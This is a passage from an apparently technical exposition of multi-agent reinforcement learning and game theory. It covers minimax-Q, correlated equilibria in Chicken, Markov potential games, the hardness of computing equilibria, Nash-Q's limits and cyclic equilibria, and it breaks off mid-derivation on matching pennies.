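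Littman tested the method on the simplified soccer game, which has two players on a grid of four rows and five columns. Each player could move in four directions or stand still, and the program carried out the two moves in random order. A player with the ball lost it by trying to enter the other's square. A defender could therefore block any attacker whose next move it could predict. Littman trained policies for a million steps with each method, either against a random opponent or against another learner of the same kind. He then froze each policy and used Q-learning to train a challenger to beat it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

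| Training | Random opponent | Hand-written opponent | Trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, against random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, against random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

Neither Q-learning policy scored against its challenger, as expected if every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Littman attributed the 76.3% score against the hand-written opponent to luck, because the policy that achieved it happened to have learned a defence that stopped this particular opponent. An optimal policy would break even against any challenger, so the minimax-Q policies were still well short of optimal. Littman attributed this shortfall to too little training.

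In his later retrospective, Littman also acknowledges that an uncooperative opponent may keep the learner from seeing much of the game, so the learner can play very badly in states it never practised. He prefers the guarantees of R-Max, a later algorithm that builds a model of the game and treats little-visited states as highly rewarding until it has explored them.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes a different criticism, that minimax-Q plays its equilibrium policy even against opponents it could exploit. In the two-state game, suppose Player 2 always shows heads in state 0 and plays right in state 1. The equilibrium policy still earns Player 1 only 4.737, while always playing heads and up would earn 19.47. That is risky, however, if Player 2 can change its policy.

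### Equilibria in general-sum games

Shapley's proof doesn't carry over to general-sum games. It replaces the maximum with the value of a zero-sum matrix game, but a general-sum matrix game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so no single number can serve as its value. Fink's theorem that a stationary equilibrium always exists, which M. Takahashi also proved in 1964, therefore needs a different argument.

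Sorin proves the theorem by looking for a fixed point among policies instead of values. For any stationary profile x, the values each agent would earn if everyone followed x define a stage game at each state. T(x) is the set of all profiles in which every agent plays a best response to x in those stage games, so x is an equilibrium if it belongs to T(x). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an x exists, provided that any mixture of two profiles is also a profile and any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Mixed policies meet both requirements. If heads and tails are both best responses, for example, so is any mixture of them. Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply when only deterministic policies are allowed, because a mixture of two different deterministic policies is not deterministic.

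Deng and colleagues give another proof, which uses a rule for updating policies. The rule raises each action's probability by the amount, if any, that the action beats the agent's current value, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In matching pennies, if Player 2 shows heads with probability 0.6 and Player 1 tosses a fair coin, heads is worth 0.2 more to Player 1 than its current policy. The rule raises Player 1's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.7/1.2, or about 0.58. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some profile unchanged, and any such profile is an equilibrium. But repeating the rule won't necessarily lead to an equilibrium, and in matching pennies the probabilities spiral away from one half.

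If the payoffs of a one-shot game with two players and two actions each are all drawn independently at random, the chance that it has no deterministic equilibrium is one in eight. For zero-sum games, the chance is one in three. *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* cites results showing that, as the number of actions grows, the chance that a random two-player game has a deterministic equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but falls to zero if the game is zero-sum. Real games don't have random payoffs, and several important classes of games always have a deterministic equilibrium.

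### Games that keep a deterministic equilibrium

A common-payoff game has a deterministic equilibrium because a planner who chose every agent's action would face an MDP whose actions are the joint actions. This MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, which assigns each agent its own deterministic policy. No agent can gain by changing its policy alone, because a change that raised its return would also raise the planner's return above the maximum. Garrido-Merchán warns that independent learners may still miss the optimum. If several joint actions are optimal, each agent may aim for a different one, and their combined actions may not be optimal.

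In a turn-based zero-sum game, such as backgammon, only one player has a choice in each state. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* describes each state as owned by one player, and an MDP as the special case in which the maximising player owns every state that involves a choice. Because only one player chooses, the matrix at each state has a single row or column, so its value is the maximum or minimum of its entries, which one action achieves. By Shapley's theorem, both players therefore have deterministic optimal policies. Mixing can't conceal a move, since the opponent sees it before replying. If Player 1 had to reveal its choice first in each round of the two-state game, the value from state 0 would be −5.263, the same as Player 1's best deterministic guarantee. The argument applies only to zero-sum games, and some turn-based general-sum games have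 only mixed stationary equilibria.

Common-payoff games also belong to a wider class. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, call a game a Markov potential game if a single function Ψ, the potential, tracks every agent's gains and losses from changing its own policy. For every state s, agent i and alternative policy π′ᵢ, and whatever policies the others follow,

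Ψ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Ψ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

In a common-payoff game, the shared value function is the potential. The prisoner's dilemma also has a potential, although its agents have different rewards. Its potential is 0 if both cooperate, 2 if only one defects, and 3 if both defect. Matching pennies has no potential. Four switches lead round its table and back to the starting cell, and each gains 2 for the player who switches. A potential would therefore have to be 8 higher on returning to the same cell, which is impossible.

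Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium. Their proof starts from a profile of policies with the highest possible potential, averaged over the starting states. One agent switches to a deterministic best response while the others keep their policies. Its return can't fall, so the potential can't fall either and stays at its maximum. After each agent has done this in turn, every policy is deterministic and the potential is still at its maximum, so no agent can gain by changing its policy.

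You can't always tell whether a game is a Markov potential game by checking each state separately. Leonardos and colleagues construct games in which every state is a potential game but the whole is not, because the agents' actions also affect which state comes next. If the actions don't affect the transitions, a potential at every state is enough to make the whole game a Markov potential game. They also find Markov potential games that contain zero-sum states.

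The potential also makes learning easier. In policy gradient learning, each agent repeatedly makes small changes to its action probabilities in the direction that most increases its own return. In a Markov potential game, this direction also most increases Ψ, so agents learning separately and simultaneously all work to increase the same function, without needing to know Ψ. Leonardos and colleagues show that the agents reach a profile from which none can gain more than ε within a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². If they must estimate the gradients from sampled play while continuing to explore, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64.

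However, the potential doesn't measure how well the agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is highest when both agents defect, which leaves both worse off than if both cooperated.

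## What does a correlated equilibrium add, and what does it cost?

Agents that randomise independently sometimes choose joint actions that none of them wants. A correlated equilibrium can avoid these outcomes by giving the agents related signals. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, proposed letting agents base their actions on private information about a common random event. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, recast the idea in terms of recommended actions, which makes the equilibria easier to compute without changing which outcomes are possible.

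### The game of Chicken

Two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Each can dare, meaning drive on, or yield. Aumann's 1987 paper uses these payoffs:

| | Driver 2: dare | Driver 2: yield |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: dare | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Driver 1: yield | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

In each of the two deterministic equilibria, one driver dares and the other yields. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver dares with probability ⅓. If one driver dares with probability x, the other's expected reward is 7(1 − x) for daring and 2x + 6(1 − x) for yielding. These are equal at x = ⅓, where both are 4.67. The drivers then crash one time in nine.

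Suppose a mediator draws one of three equally likely cards, A, B or C. Driver 1 learns only whether the card is A, and dares if it is. Driver 2 learns only whether the card is C, and dares if it is. Each yields otherwise. They never crash, and each has an expected payoff of (7 + 6 + 2)/3 = 5.

Neither driver gains by ignoring the card. If it is A, Driver 1 knows that Driver 2 will yield, so Driver 1's payoff is 7 from daring and 6 from yielding. If it isn't A, then B and C are equally likely, so Driver 2 is as likely to yield as to dare. Driver 1's expected payoff is then 4 from yielding and 3.5 from daring. *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes how the 1974 paper used the same device in a slightly larger game.

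The drivers do better still if B is more likely. If A and C each have probability p, each driver expects 6 − 3p. But as p falls, a driver advised to yield becomes more confident that the other will yield too, and below p = ¼ that driver would do better by daring. In the best symmetric correlated equilibrium, therefore, both drivers yield with probability ½, each dares alone with probability ¼, and each expects 5.25.

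Each driver dares a quarter of the time in this equilibrium. If they kept those frequencies but chose their actions independently, they would crash one time in sixteen and have an expected payoff of 5.06 each. Either driver could then raise their own payoff to 5.25 by always daring, but if both did so, both would get nothing. A full description of the solution therefore has to include the signal as well as each agent's action probabilities.

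The drivers must also not see each other's advice. If Driver 1 saw card B, Driver 1 would know that Driver 2 was about to yield, and would dare. Drivers can use a public signal, such as a traffic light, only to select among Nash equilibria, because everyone learns the same thing from it. Tossing a coin between the two deterministic equilibria gives each driver an average payoff of 4.5, which is less than in the mixed equilibrium.

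### The inequalities

Let p(a) be the probability that the mediator draws joint action a. Then p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every action aᵢ that the mediator might recommend to it, and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. Dividing by the total probability of the recommendation aᵢ turns this into a comparison of expected payoffs for an agent that has just heard it.

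In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent compares following all its recommendations with playing bᵢ every time. There is one inequality for each agent and each bᵢ, and the sum runs over all joint actions a:

Σ p(a) [ uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0

Summing the first set of inequalities over aᵢ gives the second, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray note that the two concepts are equivalent when every agent has only two actions, as in Chicken.

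All these inequalities are linear in the unknown probabilities p(a), so a linear program can find an equilibrium of either kind and can pick the one with the highest total payoff. For Chicken, the program has four unknowns and four incentive inequalities. A Nash equilibrium also requires p(a) to be a product of separate probabilities for each agent, which isn't a linear condition. The linear program grows quickly with the number of agents because it has one unknown for each joint action. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions.

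A correlated equilibrium never recommends a strictly dominated action, meaning one that pays less than some alternative whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for both agents to defect, so a mediator can't help. Coarse correlated equilibria can include dominated actions, as in this example that Forges and Ray take from Moulin and Vial:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
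|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Centre | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Bottom is worse for Player 1 than top in every column, and middle is worse for Player 2 than left in every row. Once we rule these out, top and left are the best remaining choices, so the only correlated equilibrium is top-left, which pays 3 each. A mediator could instead choose top-left, centre-middle or bottom-right with equal probability. Each player then gets 4 on average by following the mediator's advice, and at most 2.67 by playing any fixed action. The mediator's distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though Player 1 plays a dominated action a third of the time.

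When advised to play bottom, Player 1 can infer that Player 2 will play right, and could earn 4 instead of 2 by playing top. The arrangement therefore works only if the players commit to the device before they hear its advice. This commitment can bring gains that advice alone can't. Forges and Ray cite models of competing firms and of contributions to public goods in which correlated equilibria offer nothing beyond Nash equilibria, while coarse correlated equilibria give the players substantially higher payoffs.

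### Learning without regret

Agents can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Suppose they play a matrix game for many rounds. An agent's regret for action b is how much more it would have earned per round by always playing b, with the other agents' actions unchanged. A no-regret algorithm ensures that an agent's largest regret approaches zero or less as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other agents do.

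Let p(a) now be the share of rounds in which the agents played a. Agent i's regret for b is then

Σ p(a) [ uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) ]

This is the left-hand side of the coarse inequality with its sign reversed. If no agent's regret exceeds ε, the frequencies of play satisfy every coarse inequality to within ε. The agents may draw their actions independently in each round, but they react to the same history, so their actions can be correlated over the whole run. The result applies only to these long-run frequencies, so the agents' current policies may keep cycling.

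Garrido-Merchán points out that people often credit this kind of learning with reaching correlated equilibria, although the guarantee covers only coarse correlated equilibria. In the three-by-three game, players who rotated through top-left, centre-middle and bottom-right would earn 4 per round and have no regret, even though Player 1 would play bottom, a dominated action, every third round. An algorithm that favours actions according to what they would have earned so far rules this out, because bottom falls further behind top in every round and the algorithm gradually abandons it.

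To guarantee a correlated equilibrium, an algorithm has to control a stricter quantity called swap regret. For each action a that the agent has played, swap regret measures how much the agent would have gained by playing another action b in only the rounds where it played a.

### Signals in a game with many states

In a Markov game, a joint policy can specify a distribution over joint actions for each state, and the mediator draws its advice from that distribution whenever play reaches the state. The timing of the advice matters, as Forges and Ray show with a two-stage example from Roger Myerson. Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 3, or enter the second stage, where one pair of actions gives 2 to Player 1 and 7 to Player 2, another gives 7 to Player 1 and 2 to Player 2, and every other pair gives both players 0.

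If the mediator gives all its advice before the game starts, Player 1 will enter only when advised to go for the 7, because staying out gives 3 and the other good outcome gives Player 1 only 2. Player 2 therefore can't expect more than 3. But if the mediator waits until Player 1 has entered, then tosses a fair coin to choose between the two good outcomes, each player can expect 4.5 if Player 1 enters. A designer may therefore need to supply new signals throughout the game.

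Correlated-Q learning, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed in 2003, carries this idea into reinforcement learning. It resembles minimax-Q, but keeps a separate estimate Qᵢ(s, a) for each agent and joint action. These estimates form a stage game at each state. The algorithm solves a linear program to find a correlated equilibrium σ of the stage game at the next state s′, and updates each agent's estimate:

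Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ Σ σ(a′) Qᵢ(s′, a′) ]

where the sum runs over joint actions a′ at s′. A stage game can have many correlated equilibria, so the agents also need a common rule for choosing one. If the rule is to maximise total payoff, they choose the 5.25 equilibrium in Chicken. Deng and colleagues list correlated-Q among early attempts that relied on strong assumptions, and methods of this type can fail to settle on a stationary equilibrium.

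### How hard these equilibria are to compute

If the game has a fixed number of steps, backward induction finds a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. In the last step, every state is a matrix game, which a linear program can solve. The equilibrium payoffs become the future values in the stage games one step earlier, and the process repeats back to the first step. The resulting policy depends on the time step as well as the state.

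The same method works approximately for a discounted game without a time limit, because distant rewards have little weight. With γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 46 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight, so the agents can follow the computed policy for 46 steps and then do anything. For large games, this takes much less computation than any known method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

A stationary policy is harder to find because it has no last step to start from. The future values in each stage game must equal the values that the chosen equilibria produce, and changing the equilibrium in one state can change the stage games in every other state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give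 fast algorithms for a class of problems that always have solutions but that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, including finding Nash equilibria of one-shot games.

The standard problem in this class involves a huge collection of one-way paths. A short program gives the next and previous points for any point on a path. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. Another end must exist because a finite path can't have only one, but following the path to it might take impractically long.

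The hardness result of Daskalakis and colleagues holds even with two players who take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed error tolerance. It applies when the equilibrium condition must hold from every state. If the condition only has to hold on average over the starting states, hardness at a fixed tolerance depends on an unproved conjecture.

Their proof uses turn-based games, which have no simultaneous choices to correlate. In these games, any coarse correlated equilibrium becomes a Nash equilibrium if each player ignores the signal and follows its own action probabilities. This left open whether the problem is easier in games where correlation matters. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games in which both players affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects the transitions.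 It shows that the problem is still PPAD-hard, even with two actions per player.

The proof uses a game that simulates a logic circuit. Each variable in the circuit has a state in the game, where one player's action probabilities encode the variable's value. The rewards and transitions are set so that a player can gain by deviating whenever a logic gate's output is wrong, so any equilibrium gives values that satisfy every gate.

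Farina and colleagues also found a way to avoid the difficulty in games with a single controller. The players draw one shared random number at the start, and each uses it to choose a deterministic stationary policy. No-regret learning can then efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each policy depends only on the current state, but the initial draw links the players' actions across states and across repeat visits. A stationary joint policy creates no such link, because the mediator draws afresh at every visit.

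Learning an unknown game is harder than solving a known one, because the agents must also explore. For time-dependent policies, Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm whose data requirement grows linearly with the number of agents, whereas an earlier method's grew exponentially. If the agents run the algorithm without a central coordinator, they need shared randomness.

Finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Deng and colleagues show that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is both PPAD-hard and in PPAD. Adding states to a one-shot game therefore doesn't move the problem into a harder class. They also cite a result that deciding whether a Markov game has a deterministic equilibrium is PSPACE-hard,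 and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than PPAD-complete ones. All these results concern the worst case, and a particular game may be easy.

### When the agents can drop the signal

In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player ignores the signal in a coarse correlated equilibrium and keeps only its own action probabilities, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the coarse correlated equilibrium gives Player 1 an expected payoff of v. Player 1 can't get more than v by committing to its own policy, so Player 2's action probabilities alone hold Player 1 to at most v. By the same argument, Player 1's probabilities guarantee it at least v.

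In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, Kalogiannis and Panageas extend this to networks of agents. For example, the agents could be shops, where each pair competes for the customers who live between them. Each shop chooses one price for all its customers, and its reward is the sum of its results against its neighbours. The network is zero-sum if the shops' rewards add up to zero.

If only one agent controls the transitions in each state, any coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game again gives a Nash equilibrium when the agents drop the signal. A deviating shop's reward depends on each neighbour's price separately, so correlation between two neighbours' prices doesn't affect it. The correlation doesn't affect the next state either, because that depends on only one agent's action. With a fixed number of steps, Kalogiannis and Panageas can therefore find an approximate Nash equilibrium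 efficiently by finding a coarse correlated one. When two or more agents jointly control the transitions, dropping the signal doesn't always give a Nash equilibrium.

### Shared limits

Agents may also face limits that depend on what the others do, such as a cap on several countries' total emissions. Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, define a constrained correlated equilibrium as a joint policy that respects every limit and in which no agent can gain by changing its own behavior unless it breaks one of its own limits.

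Without constraints, checking deterministic changes is enough, such as "when the advice is to yield, dare". With constraints, an agent may gain from a randomised change even when every profitable deterministic one would break a limit. The delivery robot in the earlier example gained this way by taking the fast route 30% of the time. Ni and colleagues show that one must also check randomised changes, but only those that depend on the current state, time step and recommendation, not those that also use earlier history.

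Constraints also make it less certain that an equilibrium exists. When agents have separate limits, the known proof assumes that each can satisfy its own with room to spare, whatever the others do. For cars, this would mean that each driver can always avoid a collision alone. Ni and colleagues give an example of a two-player game that violates this assumption and has no equilibrium. They also prove that an equilibrium exists under a much weaker condition when all the agents share the same limits.

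### What a designer has to supply

A designer who wants a correlated equilibrium has to provide a source of randomness and a way to send each agent its advice, privately where the equilibrium depends on secrecy. If two programs share a random seed and the rule that turns it into actions, each can compute the other's advice. In Chicken, a program advised to yield would then dare whenever the other was also advised to yield. The 5.25 equilibrium therefore needs either a mediator that sends separate messages or programs that can't act on what they infer about each other's advice.

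The agents must also agree about the probabilities. Aumann's 1987 paper shows why with a two-player zero-sum game in which each player thinks the signals favour it. Both follow their signals and expect to win 3, although their winnings must add up to zero. If they agreed on the probabilities, Player 1 would win 1 and Player 2 would lose 1 in the only correlated equilibrium.

The players may not need a mediator if they start with the same beliefs and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given its own information. Aumann showed that an outside observer's probabilities for their joint actions must then form a correlated equilibrium. But the theorem doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium, so a designer who wants the drivers to earn 5.25 still has to arrange the information that leads to that payoff.

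There is some evidence that people follow a mediator's advice when it is in their interest. Forges and Ray report an experiment with Chicken, by John Duffy and Nick Feltovich, in which people followed about 75% of recommendations from devices that were correlated equilibria and 53% from one that wasn't. Even with the equilibrium devices, people didn't follow about a quarter of the recommendations, which matters because a driver's incentive to follow advice in Chicken depends on the other driver following it too. At the 5.25 equilibrium, a driver advised to yield is indifferent between yielding and daring, so any extra chance that the other driver will yield makes daring the better choice. A designer can allow for this by using the three equally likely cards instead, which lowers each driver's payoff to 5 but makes following advice to yield better than daring by 0.5.

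## Why do the rewards not settle how agents behave in a general-sum game?

In a general-sum game, knowing every agent's reward function may not be enough to predict what the agents will do. The game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. Even if it has only one, the action values a learning algorithm stores may not determine the equilibrium policies. Agents that learn by trial and error may also never reach an equilibrium.

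### Equilibria that do not fit together

In a two-player zero-sum game, having several equilibria causes no problem. Each of Player 1's equilibrium policies guarantees Player 1 at least the value of the game, and each of Player 2's prevents Player 1 from getting more. If the players choose policies from different equilibria, Player 1 still gets that value, and the new pair is also an equilibrium.

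Chicken lacks this property. If each driver plays its part in the equilibrium where it alone dares, both dare and they crash. Garrido-Merchán notes that zero-sum games with three or more agents lack the property too. For example, suppose Chicken had a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the drivers' total. The three payoffs would add up to zero, but the drivers would face the same problem.

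Agents can end up at a bad equilibrium even when they all have the same reward. In Garrido-Merchán's penalty game, both agents receive the number in the cell:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The deterministic equilibria are the three cells on the diagonal, worth 10, 6 and 4. A planner who controlled both agents would choose the one worth 10. But suppose each agent learns separately while its partner is still exploring by choosing actions uniformly at random. Action A is then worth (10 − 20 + 0)/3 = −3.33 on average, B is worth −4.67 and C is worth 1.33. Both agents therefore start to favour C, which makes C an even better reply, and they settle on the equilibrium worth 4. If the partner splits its remaining probability evenly between B and C, A is the best reply only when the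 partner plays A more than about 55% of the time.

Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation, because each agent judges an action by its average result over everything the partner might do. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses an older version of the game, from Claus and Boutilier. The agents can earn 10 by coordinating in either of two ways, but they get a penalty k if each tries a different one. They can also earn 2 with a safe action. Against a random partner, the safe action has the higher average result whenever k is below −8. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports results that fit this threshold. With no penalty, every method it tested scored 250, which is 10 a round over 25 rounds. With k at −25 or lower, the baseline methods scored 50, or 2 a round, while a method with an optimistic update still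 scored 250.

An optimistic learner gives more weight to an action's good results than to its bad ones, on the assumption that the partner will learn to cooperate. But it can't always distinguish a partner's mistake from bad luck, so when rewards are random, it may prefer an action that occasionally gives a high reward but is poor on average.

Letting the agents learn from a shared estimate of each joint action's value does not help on its own. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that each agent's policy update is, on average, the same as it would be with a separate estimate. The shared estimate correctly assigns a high value to the best joint action, but each agent still adjusts its policy according to what its partner currently does.

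### Two games with the same action values

A game with a single stationary equilibrium has no selection problem, but a learner may still be unable to find the equilibrium from its action values. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) proves this with a two-state game in which only Player 1 acts in state 1 and only Player 2 acts in state 2. Each can keep the turn or pass it to the other, and γ is 0.75.

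| State | Choice | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium. If Player 2 always keeps, Player 1 prefers to send, which is worth 9 from state 1 instead of 4. If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 prefers to send too, which is worth 5.14 instead of 4. Player 1 then prefers to keep, which is worth 4 instead of 0, so Player 2 goes back to keeping. This is surprising because players who take turns don't need to randomize to hide their moves from each other.

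In the mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between keeping and sending. Player 1 can get 4 from state 1 by always keeping, so sending must also be worth 4, and state 2 must therefore be worth 4/0.75 = 16/3 to Player 1. From state 2, Player 1 gets 3 + 0.75 × 16/3 = 7 if Player 2 keeps and 0.75 × 4 = 3 if Player 2 sends. If Player 2 sends with probability q, then 7 − 4q = 16/3, so q = 5/12. The same calculation for Player 2 shows that Player 1 sends with probability ⅔. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that this is the only stationary equilibrium, even if we allow correlated policies.

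*Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) presents a version of this game in which Player 1 gets an extra x for sending and an extra x whenever Player 2 keeps. With x = 1, sending must still be worth 4 to Player 1, so 1 + 0.75 V₁(2) = 4, and state 2 is now worth only 4 to Player 1. Player 1 still gets 3 + 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 7 if Player 2 keeps and 3 if Player 2 sends. Player 2's rewards and action values haven't changed either. Every Q-value is therefore the same as in the old game, but now 7 − 4q = 4, so Player 2 must send with probability ¾.

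The Q-values alone don't distinguish the two games, so no rule for turning Q-values into policies can be right in both. The same construction works for any x between −1 and 7/4, which gives infinitely many such games.

In an MDP, the value of a state is the largest of its Q-values. In the turn-taking game, Player 1's value in state 2 is an average of 7 and 3, weighted by Player 2's probabilities. Player 2's Q-values are both 4, so those probabilities, and therefore Player 1's value, can't be worked out from the Q-values. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might avoid this problem by storing state values as well as Q-values, although they knew of none that did.

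### What this means for Nash-Q

Nash-Q, an algorithm by Junling Hu and Michael Wellman, works like correlated-Q but uses a Nash equilibrium of each stage game instead of a correlated one. It fails in the turn-taking game because its final step is to read a policy from the Q-values. Garrido-Merchán gives two further reasons why Nash-Q can fail. First, as with correlated-Q, the agents need a common rule for choosing among the equilibria of a stage game. Second, even with such a rule, the update isn't a contraction. Suppose the rule picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and the two candidates have payoffs (4, 1) and (1, 3.9). If the 3.9 rises by 0.2, the rule picks the second equilibrium instead, and the first agent's value falls from 4 to 1. Small errors in the estimates can therefore become large ones, which never happens with a maximum or a minimax value.

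The convergence proof for Nash-Q avoids these problems by making strong assumptions. It requires that either all stage games that come up during learning have a joint action that is best for every agent, or all of them have a saddle point. It also requires the agents to always choose equilibria of that type. Garrido-Merchán points out that nobody can check these conditions in advance, and that they effectively limit the result to cooperative and zero-sum games.

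In Littman's 2001 friend-or-foe method, the designer labels each opponent as a friend, who will help to maximise the agent's payoff, or a foe, who will minimise it. The method always converges, but Zinkevich and colleagues show that in turn-taking games like the one above, it converges to policies that aren't an equilibrium.

### Equilibria that cycle

Value iteration, which applies the Bellman update repeatedly, does find something useful in the turn-taking game. Start with all values at zero and let each player choose its better action in every round. From the second round on, the choices repeat every five rounds. Value iteration works backwards from the end of the game, so reversing the order gives a plan for playing forwards:

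| Step of the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, if in state 1 | keep | keep | keep | send | send |
| Player 2, if in state 2 | keep | keep | send | send | keep |

If both players follow this plan forever, neither can gain by departing from it at any step. Zinkevich and colleagues call such a plan a cyclic equilibrium. It is a finite list of stationary policies that the agents repeat in a fixed order. The players need a shared clock but no memory of each other's behaviour, unlike in tit-for-tat, where each player copies the other's last move.

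Once play reaches state 2, the plan keeps it there for four steps and then moves it to state 1 for one step. Counting from step 5 of the cycle, Player 1 earns 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 and Player 2 earns 1, 1, 1, 0, 3. At that point the plan is worth 9.10 to Player 1 and 4.28 to Player 2, compared with 5.33 and 4 from the same state in the stationary equilibrium. Restricting the players to stationary policies can therefore lower both players' returns.

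Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random turn-taking games with deterministic transitions and rewards between 0 and 99. They generated 1,000 games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Of the games in which value iteration failed to find a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that value iteration missed. But value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99% of all the games, counting a stationary policy as a cycle of length one.

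When both players moved at the same time, finding a stationary equilibrium became harder as the number of states grew. In 26% of games with ten states and three actions, none of the eight selection rules that Greenwald and colleagues tried reached one. With a rule that maximised total payoff, value iteration still found a cyclic correlated equilibrium in about 99% of games. The games were random, so they may not resemble the ones designers care about. Greenwald and colleagues also left open whether every turn-taking game has a deterministic cyclic equilibrium.

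Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, later reached the stationary equilibrium of the turn-taking game by running a separate no-regret algorithm in each state and using its current policy to update the Q-values. Two of the six algorithms they tried settled on the correct probability of ⅔ for Player 1, while the other four kept cycling and had the wrong average. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the algorithms' policies depend on the history of the Q-values, not just their final values. Kash and colleagues had no proof of convergence, and each player had access to the other's current policy during training.

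Discounting guarantees that a stationary equilibrium exists, even if it is hard to find. Without discounting there may be none. *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) gives an example with three players sitting in a circle. At each step, each player decides whether to quit, and the game ends as soon as anyone does. A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player clockwise gets 3, and the remaining player gets 0. If two players quit together, the one immediately clockwise of the other gets 0, and the other two players get 1 each. If all three quit together, or nobody ever quits, they all get 0.

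Suppose each player quits with a fixed probability at every step. If nobody ever quits, any player gains by quitting. If only Player 1 quits, Player 3 gets 0 and would do better to quit first. If only Players 1 and 2 quit, Player 1 gets 1 by quitting at once and 0 by waiting, so it will quit at once, and Player 2 then does better to wait and get 3. If all three sometimes quit, Player 1 gets 0 when Player 2 quits alone and 3 when Player 3 does, and a short calculation shows that Player 1 is willing to quit only if Player 2 is more likely to quit than Player 3. By the same argument, Player 3 must be more likely to quit than Player 1, and Player 1 more likely than Player 2, but these three conditions can't all hold.

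The game does have an equilibrium in which the players take turns. Player 1 quits with probability ½ at the first step, Player 2 at the second and Player 3 at the third, and then the order repeats. Their expected payoffs at the start are 1, 2 and 1. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze proved that every equilibrium of the game is cyclic. Discounting gives the players a reason to quit sooner, and the game then has a stationary equilibrium. For γ = 0.99, each player in this equilibrium quits with a probability of about 0.01 at every step.

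### Learning that never settles

Matching pennies has one equilibrium, and its players can calculate it easily, but simple learning rules move away from it. Let p and q be the players' probabilities of showing heads, and write u = 2p − 1 and v = 2q − 1, so that both are zero at the equilibrium. Player 1's expected payoff is uv and Player 2's is −uv. If each player takes a small step of size η in the direction that raises its own payoff, the new values are u + ηv and v − ηu. Squaring and adding them gives

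(u + ηv)² + (v − ηu)² = (1 + η²)(u² + v²)

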